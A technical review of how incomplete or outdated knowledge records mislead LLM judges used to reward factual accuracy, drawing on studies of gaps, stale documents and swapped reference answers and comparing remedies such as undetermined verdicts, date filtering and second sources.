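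| Field | Share of all people with an entry | Share of Bundestag speakers with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 36.1% | 99.5% |
| Citizenship | 38.3% | 99.6% |
| Education | – | 24.0% |
| Spouse | – | 6.1% |

Not every speaker had a spouse, so the last figure overstates the gap. Kronk's figures come from a single-author preprint and are probably approximate. They imply more than two citizenship statements for each person who has any, which seems high and may mean the query counted some statements twice.

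A fact can also seem to be missing when the source contains it. In *FactNet*, human annotators checked 500 cases in which the program had retrieved the right Wikipedia page but found no text to match a Wikidata statement. They found the fact on the page in 24% of these cases. A wrong entity link can also make a fact seem to be missing.

### What scoring rules do with a gap

Suppose each relevant fact has an independent 70% chance of being in the record, and the retriever and judge make no mistakes. Suppose also that the record contradicts a false claim whenever it contains the relevant fact. A rule that requires support for every claim passes a response with five true claims 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time. A rule that rejects only contradicted claims passes a false claim whenever the relevant fact is missing, which is 30% of the time.

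| Response | Passes if every claim needs support | Passes if nothing contradicts it | Average share of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 70% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Five true claims | 17% | 100% | 0.70 |
| One false claim | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| Four true claims and one false | 0% | 30% | 0.56 |
| Five false claims | 0% | 0.2% | 0 |

A judge that requires support for every claim makes a closed-world assumption, because it penalises a true claim that is missing from the record as much as a false one. This favours short responses and widely recorded facts. When asked about a lighthouse, a policy trained this way would score higher by giving only its date than by adding three true details about its construction that the record lacks.

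A judge that looks only for contradictions, as the binary reward does, never penalises a true claim because the record has a gap. It is more lenient than the open-world reading because it rewards an unknown claim as much as a confirmed one. The rule therefore favours falsehoods about matters that records seldom cover, so an invented price for the lighthouse is less likely to be penalised than an invented date.

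Gaps in the record can reverse the order of two responses even when the judge scores each by its share of supported claims, which looks fairer on average. An accurate response with five claims scores 0.60 if the record lacks two of them, while a response with one false claim and four supported ones scores 0.80.

If the user asks what the lighthouse cost and every response in the group gives a price, the missing fact does no harm in training, because all the responses get the same score. But if one response is "I don't know" and it passes the support rule because it makes no claims, training favours declining to answer over giving a correct price.

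Sometimes the fact-checking part of a reward has nothing to check against. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that KnowRL's fact check contributed no useful signal on open-ended questions, because it retrieves Wikipedia pages by title and those questions don't come with one.

### Gaps cluster around obscure subjects

The 70% example assumes that each fact is missing independently of the others, which is unrealistic. The Bundestag speakers have nearly complete entries for birthplace and citizenship, while most other people in Wikidata lack both. Kronk's statistical tests also rejected the hypothesis that the gaps occur at random. Text sources have a similar bias. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which audits encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory, found no usable web evidence for 28.2% of what it calls frontier subjects. The paper notes that this skews its checks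 towards well-documented subjects.

Suppose the missing facts are clustered, so that the record holds every fact about 70% of people and nothing about the other 30%. Overall coverage is still 70%, but five true claims about one person now pass the support rule 70% of the time instead of 17%. Five false claims about one person pass the contradiction rule 30% of the time instead of 0.2%.

When a person has no record, the support rule rejects every biography of them throughout training, and the contradiction rule accepts every one. Most of these people are obscure, and language models make the most mistakes about obscure people, so the contradiction rule is weakest where the policy most needs correction.

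### A test with half the record removed

The calculations so far assume that the judge has no evidence beyond the record. A judge with other evidence could make up for a gap in the record, but Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* that judges often ignored such evidence when an incomplete record pointed the other way.

They tested this on Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. When a new RFC replaces an old one, the publisher's index records the link. Shah and colleagues drew 48 of these links and wrote questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this subject?" For each link they prepared four answers to similar questions:

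| Type of answer | Document it cites | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, after a new one has replaced it | No |
| Control | The new document, on the same date | Yes |
| Date control | The old document, on a date before the new one existed | Yes |
| Decoy | A different old document, which a newer one updates but does not replace | Yes |

The correct answers help identify judges that use shortcuts. A judge that rejects every old document would catch all the faults but fail the date controls. In a pilot study, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. The decoys help identify judges that reject a document whenever there is a newer one on the same subject.

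In the main experiment, the judge always saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new document. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that revealed the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. In most versions of the test, the judge also saw one line from the record giving the cited document's status. To create gaps, they deleted half the links at random. The line for a document with a deleted link then read "in force", although a newer document had replaced it. A judge got credit for catching a fault only if it gave replacement as the reason.

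The baseline was a simple lookup program without a language model, which flags exactly the documents that the record lists as replaced. With the complete record, it catches all 48 faults and raises no false alarms. The four judges caught 47 or 48 with the same record, so they added almost nothing to the lookup. With half the links deleted, the lookup catches 24 faults and misses the other 24. The next table shows how many of those 24 the judges caught:

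| Judge | Texts alone | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge reported no problem, so a developer reading the replies would have seen no sign of the gap.

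The damaged record also reduced the number of faults caught, out of all 48, from 46 to 33 for GPT-5.5 and from 43 to 25 for Gemini. If the judges' catch rates stayed the same at other levels of coverage, the record would need to hold about 93% of the links to help GPT-5.5 catch more faults, about 89% to help Gemini, and about two thirds to help Claude or Gemma. At 70% coverage, as in the earlier example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the two judges best at reading the texts, would catch more faults without the record.

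### Rewording, labels and warnings

When the link to a replacement is missing, the words "in force" are false. Changing them to "no replacement recorded" made the record accurate but hardly helped. Gemini caught five more faults and Claude two more, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Labelling the line an "unverified note from an automated tagger" worked better, as did adding a warning that the record omits some replacements. Each change brought Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude most or all of the way back to their results from the texts alone. Claude's improvement was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, but it had lost only eight catches. Gemma barely responded to the label and recovered 5 of its 13 lost catches with the warning.

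False alarms returned along with the catches. The table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly flagged:

| Judge | Texts alone | Record reads "in force" | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was right about all the decoys. The warning mentioned only missing replacements, so it gave the judges no good reason to flag more decoys. Shah and colleagues conclude that these judges probably went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. In a reward model, the warning would therefore reduce misses but cause more false alarms. Some of the false alarms are debatable, because a few of the newer documents introduce a new version of a protocol, which a reader might reasonably prefer.

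Shah and colleagues also tested whether the reply format had kept the judges from reporting conflicts. They added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons a judge could give. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, but no other judge chose it more than three times. Some of Gemini's misses therefore involved a conflict that it could report when the format allowed it.

The results from the texts alone may not hold for other documents. A new RFC often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, and the judges seem to have used this resemblance as evidence of replacement. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements with nearly identical titles but only 2 of 15 with different titles. Contract amendments can look nothing like the original contract, so a judge might catch far fewer of them without a record.

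Shah and colleagues list other limits. They tested four judges on one collection, mostly with a single run per prompt. A second random deletion gave the same pattern, but it shared 12 links with the first, so the main finding rests on 36 distinct links. The results depend heavily on which links are chosen. In the pilot, Claude lost only 1 of 11 catches when it saw the damaged record, compared with 8 of 17 in the main experiment. Gaps in real records also follow patterns, for example among recent amendments, whereas these deletions were random. An AI assistant from Claude's developer wrote the test program and drafted the analysis plan and the paper, which Shah and colleagues reviewed.

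The experiment doesn't show why the judges followed the record. They may have relied on it because nothing suggested it was incomplete, which would be reasonable. They may also have given too much weight to a short, explicit line next to two long abstracts, or treated the line as part of the question.

### A separate verdict for undetermined claims

The easiest remedy is to let the judge mark a claim as undetermined. This requires no extra search, but the designer still has to decide how to score the claim. The earlier response about the lighthouse had two supported claims, one contradicted claim and one undetermined claim about cost. Counting the undetermined claim as unsupported gives a score of 2/4 = 0.50, leaving it out gives 2/3 = 0.67, and giving it half credit gives 2.5/4 = 0.63.

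If the score leaves out claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts, a response with one supported claim and ten invented claims that nobody can check scores 1. If these claims get half credit instead, they pull every score towards 0.5, so an uncheckable claim helps a response that scores below 0.5 and hurts one that scores above it.

The label "not enough evidence" also needs a narrow definition. The prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for checking long texts, uses it both when the search results cannot verify part of a claim and when they conflict about it. Another search may settle a claim that could not be verified, but conflicting results require deciding which source to believe.

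Judges may not use the "not enough information" label where it is most needed. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), models typically chose it for fewer than 10% of claims, and they seldom needed it because the search found the matching fact-check for 97% of claims. However, they used it nearly twice as often for claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated "Pants on Fire", its rating for the most blatant falsehoods. If the same pattern held in training, a reward that ignored undetermined claims would let blatant falsehoods through more often than ordinary ones.

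Li and Ng's training reward already includes a neutral mark of this kind, but they report gains only for the whole method, so the effect of the mark itself is unclear.

### Checking whether the record can settle the claim

A reward model can also check whether the retrieved facts are enough to decide a claim before scoring it. *AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar check for a different purpose, to train a language model to build knowledge graphs from documents. For each training question, a program retrieves triples from the new graph, and a judge receives the question, the correct answer and the triples. The graph builder gets a reward of 1 if the judge decides the answer can be deduced from the triples, and 0 otherwise.

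A reward model would need a version of this check that works from the question or the claim alone, because open questions have no correct answer to show the judge. The check would also have to detect both facts that would support a claim and facts that would refute it.

The prompt in *EAGR* (2026), a method for retrieving facts from graphs, needs no correct answer. It tells a model to list the steps required to answer a question, with an entity, an attribute and a value for each. The model must leave the value blank if the facts don't give it, and must not fill it in from its own knowledge. For the question "What did the lighthouse that Ilse Marrow designed cost?", the list would be:

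| Entity | Attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marrow | designed | Averil Lighthouse |
| Averil Lighthouse | cost | (blank) |

The blank shows that the record cannot settle any claim about the cost, so the reward model could mark all of them as undetermined.

Models can be fairly good at recognising insufficient evidence. *EidosDoc* (2026), a system that answers questions about documents, reports that GPT-4o correctly declined in 94% of cases where the evidence was insufficient, while a fixed threshold on the relevance score of the retrieved text reached 98%. A strict threshold can achieve this by declining often, so the 98% means little without the share of answerable questions that it also rejects. Both results concern answering questions, not judging responses.

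The check requires at least one more model call per question, and more if the response makes claims that go beyond the question. It would also have missed the gaps in Shah and colleagues' main test. A line that reads "in force" fills in the value, so the record looks sufficient even though the link to the newer document is missing.

Detecting that kind of gap requires information about how complete the record is. Razniewski and colleagues describe programs that predict this from clues, such as whether a person has a long Wikipedia article or whether the number of values in a field has stopped changing. After training on examples with known gaps, a method combining such clues reached F1 scores of 90% to 100% on nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was marriage, because it is hard to predict whether someone had another spouse. The tests measured how well the programs predicted gaps,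 not whether the predictions would improve a judge's verdicts.

### Searching a second source

If the first source lacks a fact, the retriever can search another. Two sources that each hold 70% of the facts would together hold 91% if their gaps were independent. But both are likely to lack the same obscure subjects, so the gain will usually be smaller.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Then Retrieve*, tested this on question answering. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to search a knowledge graph first and turn to the web if the graph lacked the fact. To create gaps, they removed 40% of the triples that each question depended on. The next table gives the share of correct answers on four sets of questions:

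| Questions | Complete graph | Triples removed, no web search | Triples removed, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, up to four links | 80.7% | 62.6% | 67.2% |
| WebQSP, up to two links | 90.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| GrailQA, up to four links | 84.6% | 69.1% | 73.3% |
| SimpleQuestions, one link | 76.9% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

Web search recovered between a quarter and two fifths of the lost accuracy. Song and colleagues suspect that the web sometimes gave the right answer under a different name from the one in the answer key, so some of the remaining errors may come from scoring.

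Their training reward also depended on whether each graph was complete, which a developer wouldn't normally know. It subtracted 0.1 if the system found the answer on the web when the graph was complete, or failed to find it there when the graph was incomplete. Song and colleagues knew which graphs were incomplete because they had removed the triples themselves. When gaps occur naturally, the system has to determine without that information whether a second search is worthwhile.

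For a reward model, the extra searches would slow down training, and a web page may be less reliable than the graph it supplements.

### Withholding the reward

When no source can settle a claim, the designer can leave it out of training. Before training with the binary reward, Chen, Asai and colleagues discard entire questions if they have fewer than three reliable documents for them. The documents for the remaining questions may still not cover every claim in a response, so an invented detail can pass.

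GRPO compares the responses in a group, so to withhold the reward from one response, the program has to leave that response out before it computes the average. Suppose two responses score 1, one scores 0, and the judge cannot decide about the fourth. If the program records "no reward" as 0, the fourth response gets an advantage of −1, the same as the false one. If the program leaves the fourth response out, the other three get advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the fourth has no effect on training.

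Filtering out questions with fewer than three reliable documents protects true statements that the record lacks, but it also means that training never discourages false statements of the same kind. Questions about obscure subjects are the most likely to be removed, so the policy gets the least practice where its knowledge is weakest. The results for the binary reward come from training with this filter, so they don't show how the policy would have behaved without it.

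## When the record is outdated or contradicts what the judge remembers

A record can also state the relevant fact incorrectly, either because the entry was always wrong or because it is now outdated. When the record contradicts the judge's parametric knowledge, the judge has to choose between them, usually with no sign of which one is wrong.

### Two sources that can each be wrong

The table below compares a judge that always follows the record with one that always relies on its memory. It assumes that the response gives the true answer.

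| Record | Judge's memory | Verdict if the judge follows the record | Verdict if the judge trusts its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| Right | Wrong | Accepts | Wrongly rejects |
| Wrong | Right | Wrongly rejects | Accepts |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly rejects |

The record and the judge's memory disagree in the middle two rows, and each rule fails in one of them. Under either rule, the judge also accepts false answers that match the source it relies on when that source is wrong.

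Suppose the record is right about 95% of facts, the judge's memory is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. For 230 out of 1,000 true answers, exactly one of the two sources is right, and in 190 of those cases it is the record. A judge that always follows the record would reject 50 of the 1,000 true answers, while one that always trusts its memory would reject 200.

These averages can hide large differences between fields. The same record may be right about nearly every birthplace but wrong about many office-holders because nobody has updated it since an election. The record's errors and the judge's are also unlikely to be independent. Language models learn many of their facts from the same web pages that public knowledge graphs draw on, so after a recent change both the record and the judge may have the old answer. In that case the two agree, and the judge rejects the new answer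 with high confidence.

When the record is right, a capable judge uses it well. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell. Given the correct answer, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 99.4% of them correctly. Qwen3-8B judged 85.0% correctly and accepted 17% of the wrong answers. Removing the correct answer hurt performance far more than switching judges did.

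### How facts expire

A person's year of birth never changes, but a town's population and a drug's recommended use do. The triple (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak) is correct only for a certain period, which the triple doesn't specify.

Wikidata stores the period alongside the triple. Editors can attach a start time and an end time to a statement and give it one of three ranks. Most statements have normal rank. Preferred rank marks the best current value, and deprecated rank marks statements that editors consider wrong, as opposed to ones that used to be true. On 5 July 2024, Keir Starmer succeeded Rishi Sunak as prime minister. An up-to-date entry for the United Kingdom in August 2024 would therefore include these values under "head of government":

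| Value | Start time | End time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | 25 October 2022 | 5 July 2024 | Normal |
| Keir Starmer | 5 July 2024 | – | Preferred |

Suppose a developer downloaded the data in June 2024 as triples without dates or ranks, and kept only the current values. In August, a user asks who the UK prime minister is, and the policy answers "Keir Starmer." The retriever returns (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). A country has only one head of government at a time, so the judge marks the correct answer as contradicted.

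The effect on training can be severe. If three of four responses in a group name Starmer and one names Sunak, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of −0.58 and the outdated one an advantage of +1.73. This pushes the policy back towards an answer it had mostly stopped giving.

With the full table, a simple program could compare the date of the question with each period and choose Starmer. Ranks alone would be enough for questions about the present, but not for "Who was prime minister in March 2023?", because the right answer has only normal rank. Dates also help only if someone has entered them. Even with all its dates, a copy from June 2024 would show Sunak with a start time and no end time, so he would appear to be still in office.

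### Outdated answer keys

Reference answers also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular sets of factual questions. One answer key still lists China as the most populous country, although India now is.

A language model first picked out the questions whose answers change over time. A search program then looked up the current answers on Wikipedia and, if necessary, the wider web, and Jiang and colleagues compared these with the answer keys as of July 2025. They also tested eight language models to see how often a model gave the current answer and the old key marked it wrong. All percentages refer only to questions whose answers change:

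| Question set | Released | Outdated answers in the key | Current answers marked wrong, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five sets, presumably because it knew more of the current answers. A reward model that used these keys would penalise a policy most often where the policy's knowledge was newest.

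The reported share of outdated answers is probably too high. People who checked a sample found that about 10% of the looked-up answers did not match the evidence the program had retrieved. The figure for BoolQ is especially doubtful because it would mean that nearly two thirds of the dataset's yes-or-no answers reversed in six years.

BoolQ also comes with a passage for each question, so Jiang and colleagues could test how old text affects a model's answers. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the old answer key. With the passages, it agreed with the old key 12.2 points more often than with the current facts.

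### Old documents that overturn correct answers

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this effect in detail in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They tested question-answering models, not judges, so their results are only indirect evidence of how an outdated record would affect a verdict.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms in which official guidance had changed. A well-known legal change of this kind came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended its 40-year-old doctrine of deferring to federal agencies on unclear laws. Each model answered a question without help and then again with a document that gave the old guidance. They call an answer poisoned if it was right the first time and wrong the second.

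On the medical questions, an old document with a neutral heading overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. With this instruction, the rate ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and all four subjects.

A model that obeys the instruction will always fail this test, so the rates with the neutral heading are a fairer measure of how easily an old document misleads a model. But developers often give judges a similar instruction, to rely only on the supplied evidence, so the higher rates may be more relevant for a judge with an outdated record.

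Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models' answers changed once a document was out of date. For 50 of the changes, they showed a model the same old document twice and altered only the stated date of the question. The old guidance still applied on the first date but not on the second. The table shows how much more often the model gave the old answer on the first date than on the second. A perfect score is 100 points.

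| Model | Dates of the document and question | Also an end date, in a sentence | Also an end date, in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores in the first column are expected, because without the end date a model could succeed only if it remembered when the guidance had changed. When given the end date, the two large models used it almost perfectly, while the small ones often ignored it. A small judge may therefore need a program to compare the dates.

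A model given both an old fact and its newer version may still choose the old one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements were the newest fact and three irrelevant ones. When an older version of the same fact replaced one of the irrelevant statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. For every wrong answer, the model had chosen the older fact.

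These models also answered questions rather than judging responses. The "new" facts were invented, for example that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the old ones often matched what the models would have learned in training. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the influence of an old statement from that of the model's memory.

### Thirteen judges with the wrong reference answer

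In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. They used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA and SciQ (a collection of school science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how fast their answers change.

The wrong references were of two main kinds. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same question set. For instance, it changed Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from the tiger Shere Khan to the actor Bing Russell. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as one saying that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes.

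GPT-4o then wrote two one-sentence responses to each question, one matching the original reference and the other matching the wrong reference. Each of the thirteen judges, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, judged each response against each reference. It was supposed to accept a response if it matched the reference in the prompt and reject it otherwise. Accuracy in this study means agreement with the given reference, whether or not that reference is true.

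The next table shows results for random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns break down the judges' verdicts when they were given the wrong reference. The figures for accepted true responses are 100% minus the published accuracy on true responses.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, wrong reference | False responses accepted | True responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
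| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on parametric knowledge and disregard the reference, but GPT-4o seems to have accepted a response only if it agreed with both the reference and the model's own memory. The last two columns show that GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both the true and the false responses. A judge that used only its memory would accept the true ones and reject the false ones, for an accuracy of 0%. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to relying only on its memory, accepting more than three quarters of the true responses that the reference contradicted.

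High accuracy on this test can be a bad sign in a reward model. GPT-5 followed the instructions, but if the wrong reference were an outdated record, its verdicts would train the policy to repeat the outdated fact. GPT-4o would mostly reject both the old and the new answer, which would give the policy little to learn from. If the record is right and the judge's memory is wrong, GPT-5's behaviour is clearly better.

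Real mistakes in a record, such as naming a former prime minister as the current one, usually look more like the plausible swaps, which had a smaller effect. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22.0 points, Qwen-3-30B's by 19.1, the thinking version's by 3.5 and GPT-5's by 1.3. On PopQA, where many answers are people, GPT-4o lost 10.9 points and no other judge lost more than 6, so nearly all the judges accepted a believable wrong name when the reference gave it.

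### When judges resist the reference

Lee and colleagues also tested whether memory was the cause. They took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used that answer as the new reference. On Natural Questions, accuracy was almost the same with either reference, which shows that swapping the reference does no harm when the new one agrees with the judge's belief.

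In this test, the original reference contradicted the judge's own answer, but judges apparently followed the reference about as well as they followed their own answer. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't make a judge follow a reference less well, a point the paper does not discuss. Because the test used questions on which the judge differed from the answer key, the judge may have been less confident in its answers than it was in basic science.

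For questions about people, Lee and colleagues replaced the right name with one of the 50 most famous or 50 least famous people in PopQA. Accuracy fell much further with famous names. A judge can probably rule out Dwayne Johnson for the title role in *The Elephant Man*, but it may have no information about whether an obscure person is somebody's father. The test varied the fame of the wrong answer, not of the question's subject, so it only partly measures how well the judge had learned the fact.

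The other comparison used FreshQA's labels for how fast facts change. Judges resisted the wrong reference most on facts that never change and least on facts that change fast. This helps when the record is up to date, because judges accept corrections where their memory is most likely to be old, but when the record is out of date, they resist it least on the facts most likely to have changed.

Better prompts helped only in part. Lee and colleagues tried several with GPT-4o, and the table shows how many points of accuracy it still lost on SciQ after a swap:

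| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples of swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Reasoning made the judge follow absurd references less often and plausible ones more often. On PopQA, it reduced the loss caused by plausible swaps from 10.9 points to 2.3. Lee and colleagues read 50 random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had relied on its stored knowledge over the reference. In the Mowgli example, it labeled the reference incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and rejected the response that matched the reference.

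That counts as a failure if the judge's only task is to compare an answer with a key. But in a reward model, it would be valuable for the judge to notice that the record lists an actor as a tiger's replacement, provided the judge reported it.

### Are stronger judges worse?

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of Lee and colleagues' main tests, which suggests that newer models follow the reference closely. But Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) warn in *Task Matters* that the bias parametric knowledge causes in judges may grow as models become stronger.

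Their direct evidence about judges comes only from GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 examples. They compared these with people's verdicts using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between people. In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The response also said yes but recommended sandpaper and motor oil, as the passage in its prompt had. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The test counted that verdict as an error, though few developers would want a reward model to accept the response.

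The warning about stronger models comes from experiments in which GPT-5.2 answered multiple-choice questions. When it had to answer using only a supplied passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with passages that made implausible claims contradicting its memory than with passages that agreed with its memory. This was the largest gap among the six models. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, a plausible contradiction cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. GPT-5.2 therefore relied too much on memory in the first task and too much on the passage in the second.

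Lee and colleagues' result for GPT-5 is better evidence about judges, because GPT-5 judged responses in their study. But GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-5.2, so the warning could still be right. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones in the same family, so size alone doesn't predict how well a model will do. Training a model to reason before answering may matter more. It cut the loss on SciQ from 49.3 to 13.8 points for Qwen-3-30B, though only from 44.3 to 40.0 for the much smaller Qwen-3-4B.

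This is also in tension with the finding that judges trusted a record that lacked a replacement, even though the documents they were given pointed to one. Shah and colleagues mention the contrast with Lee and colleagues' judges and suggest that the difference depends on the task and the form of the misleading signal.

How firmly the judge remembers the fact may explain both results. Most judges in Lee and colleagues' study had probably seen many texts stating that Iceland is volcanic, so they strongly resisted a wrong reference. The status of an internet standard is obscure, so an official-looking line could easily outweigh whatever the judges in the other study inferred from the documents. The results for famous names and unchanging facts fit this idea.

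This is still only a hypothesis. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different generations of models, and GPT-5 followed wrong references even on basic science. Newer judges may instead be more likely to follow whatever the prompt contains. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same judges wrong records for facts they recall reliably, sometimes or never, and measuring how often they follow the records.

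### Adding dates to the record and the question

The most promising remedy for expired facts is to filter them by their dates of validity. The retriever can pass on only the triples that applied on the date of the question, so the judge never sees an expired fact and cannot choose it by mistake, as Poikarayil and colleagues' models did. Text rarely has an end date, so the retriever can prefer newer documents instead. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, this reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the documents had accurate dates. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move old documents to the top of the ranking.

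The developer can also put a date in the question. If the record is a copy from June 2024, the training question can be "Who was the UK's prime minister on 1 June 2024?" The correct answer then matches the record, so training doesn't penalise a policy that has learned about Starmer. This takes little work and doesn't require the record to have end dates, as long as the record was accurate when the developer copied it.

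However, the policy learns nothing about events after the copy was made, and users seldom add dates to their questions. A policy trained this way might need further training to recognise that "the prime minister" means the current one. The judge could also rely on its memory of a later prime minister despite the date. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that changing the date in a prompt has little effect on its own, so the judge should also see the date of the copy or, better, the dates when each retrieved fact was valid.

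### Reporting conflicts and training on them

Checking dates won't catch an entry that was wrong from the start, such as a misspelled name or an incorrect birth year. For these, the judge could report that the record conflicts with its memory instead of silently choosing one. But few judges are likely to do this reliably just because the reply format allows it, as the test on internet standards showed.

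A more dependable approach is to judge every response twice and withhold the reward if the verdicts differ. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge with two modes that a reward model could use for this. In one mode, the judge decides from its own knowledge whether an answer is correct, and in the other it also receives web search results.

In the earlier example with a 95% accurate record and an 80% accurate memory, this would set aside 230 of 1,000 true answers. Of the remaining 770, the judge would wrongly reject 10, or 1.3%, compared with 5% when it always follows the record. However, this method requires twice as many calls to the judge and provides less training on facts the judge doesn't know. The gain disappears if both sources are out of date in the same way.

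Lee and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, training judges on examples in which the right verdict requires overriding their own beliefs. This should help a judge use a correct record better, but a judge trained only on such examples would learn to always follow the record, and so would follow outdated triples more readily than before. The Thinking-supervised Reward Model can overrule documents, so it has the opposite risk of rejecting a correct one.

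To avoid teaching either rule, a training set would need both kinds of conflict, along with clues to which source is right, such as an end date, the publisher's reliability or a second source that confirms the fact. Without such clues, the judge could learn only which source was right more often in the training data, and would trust that source in every conflict.
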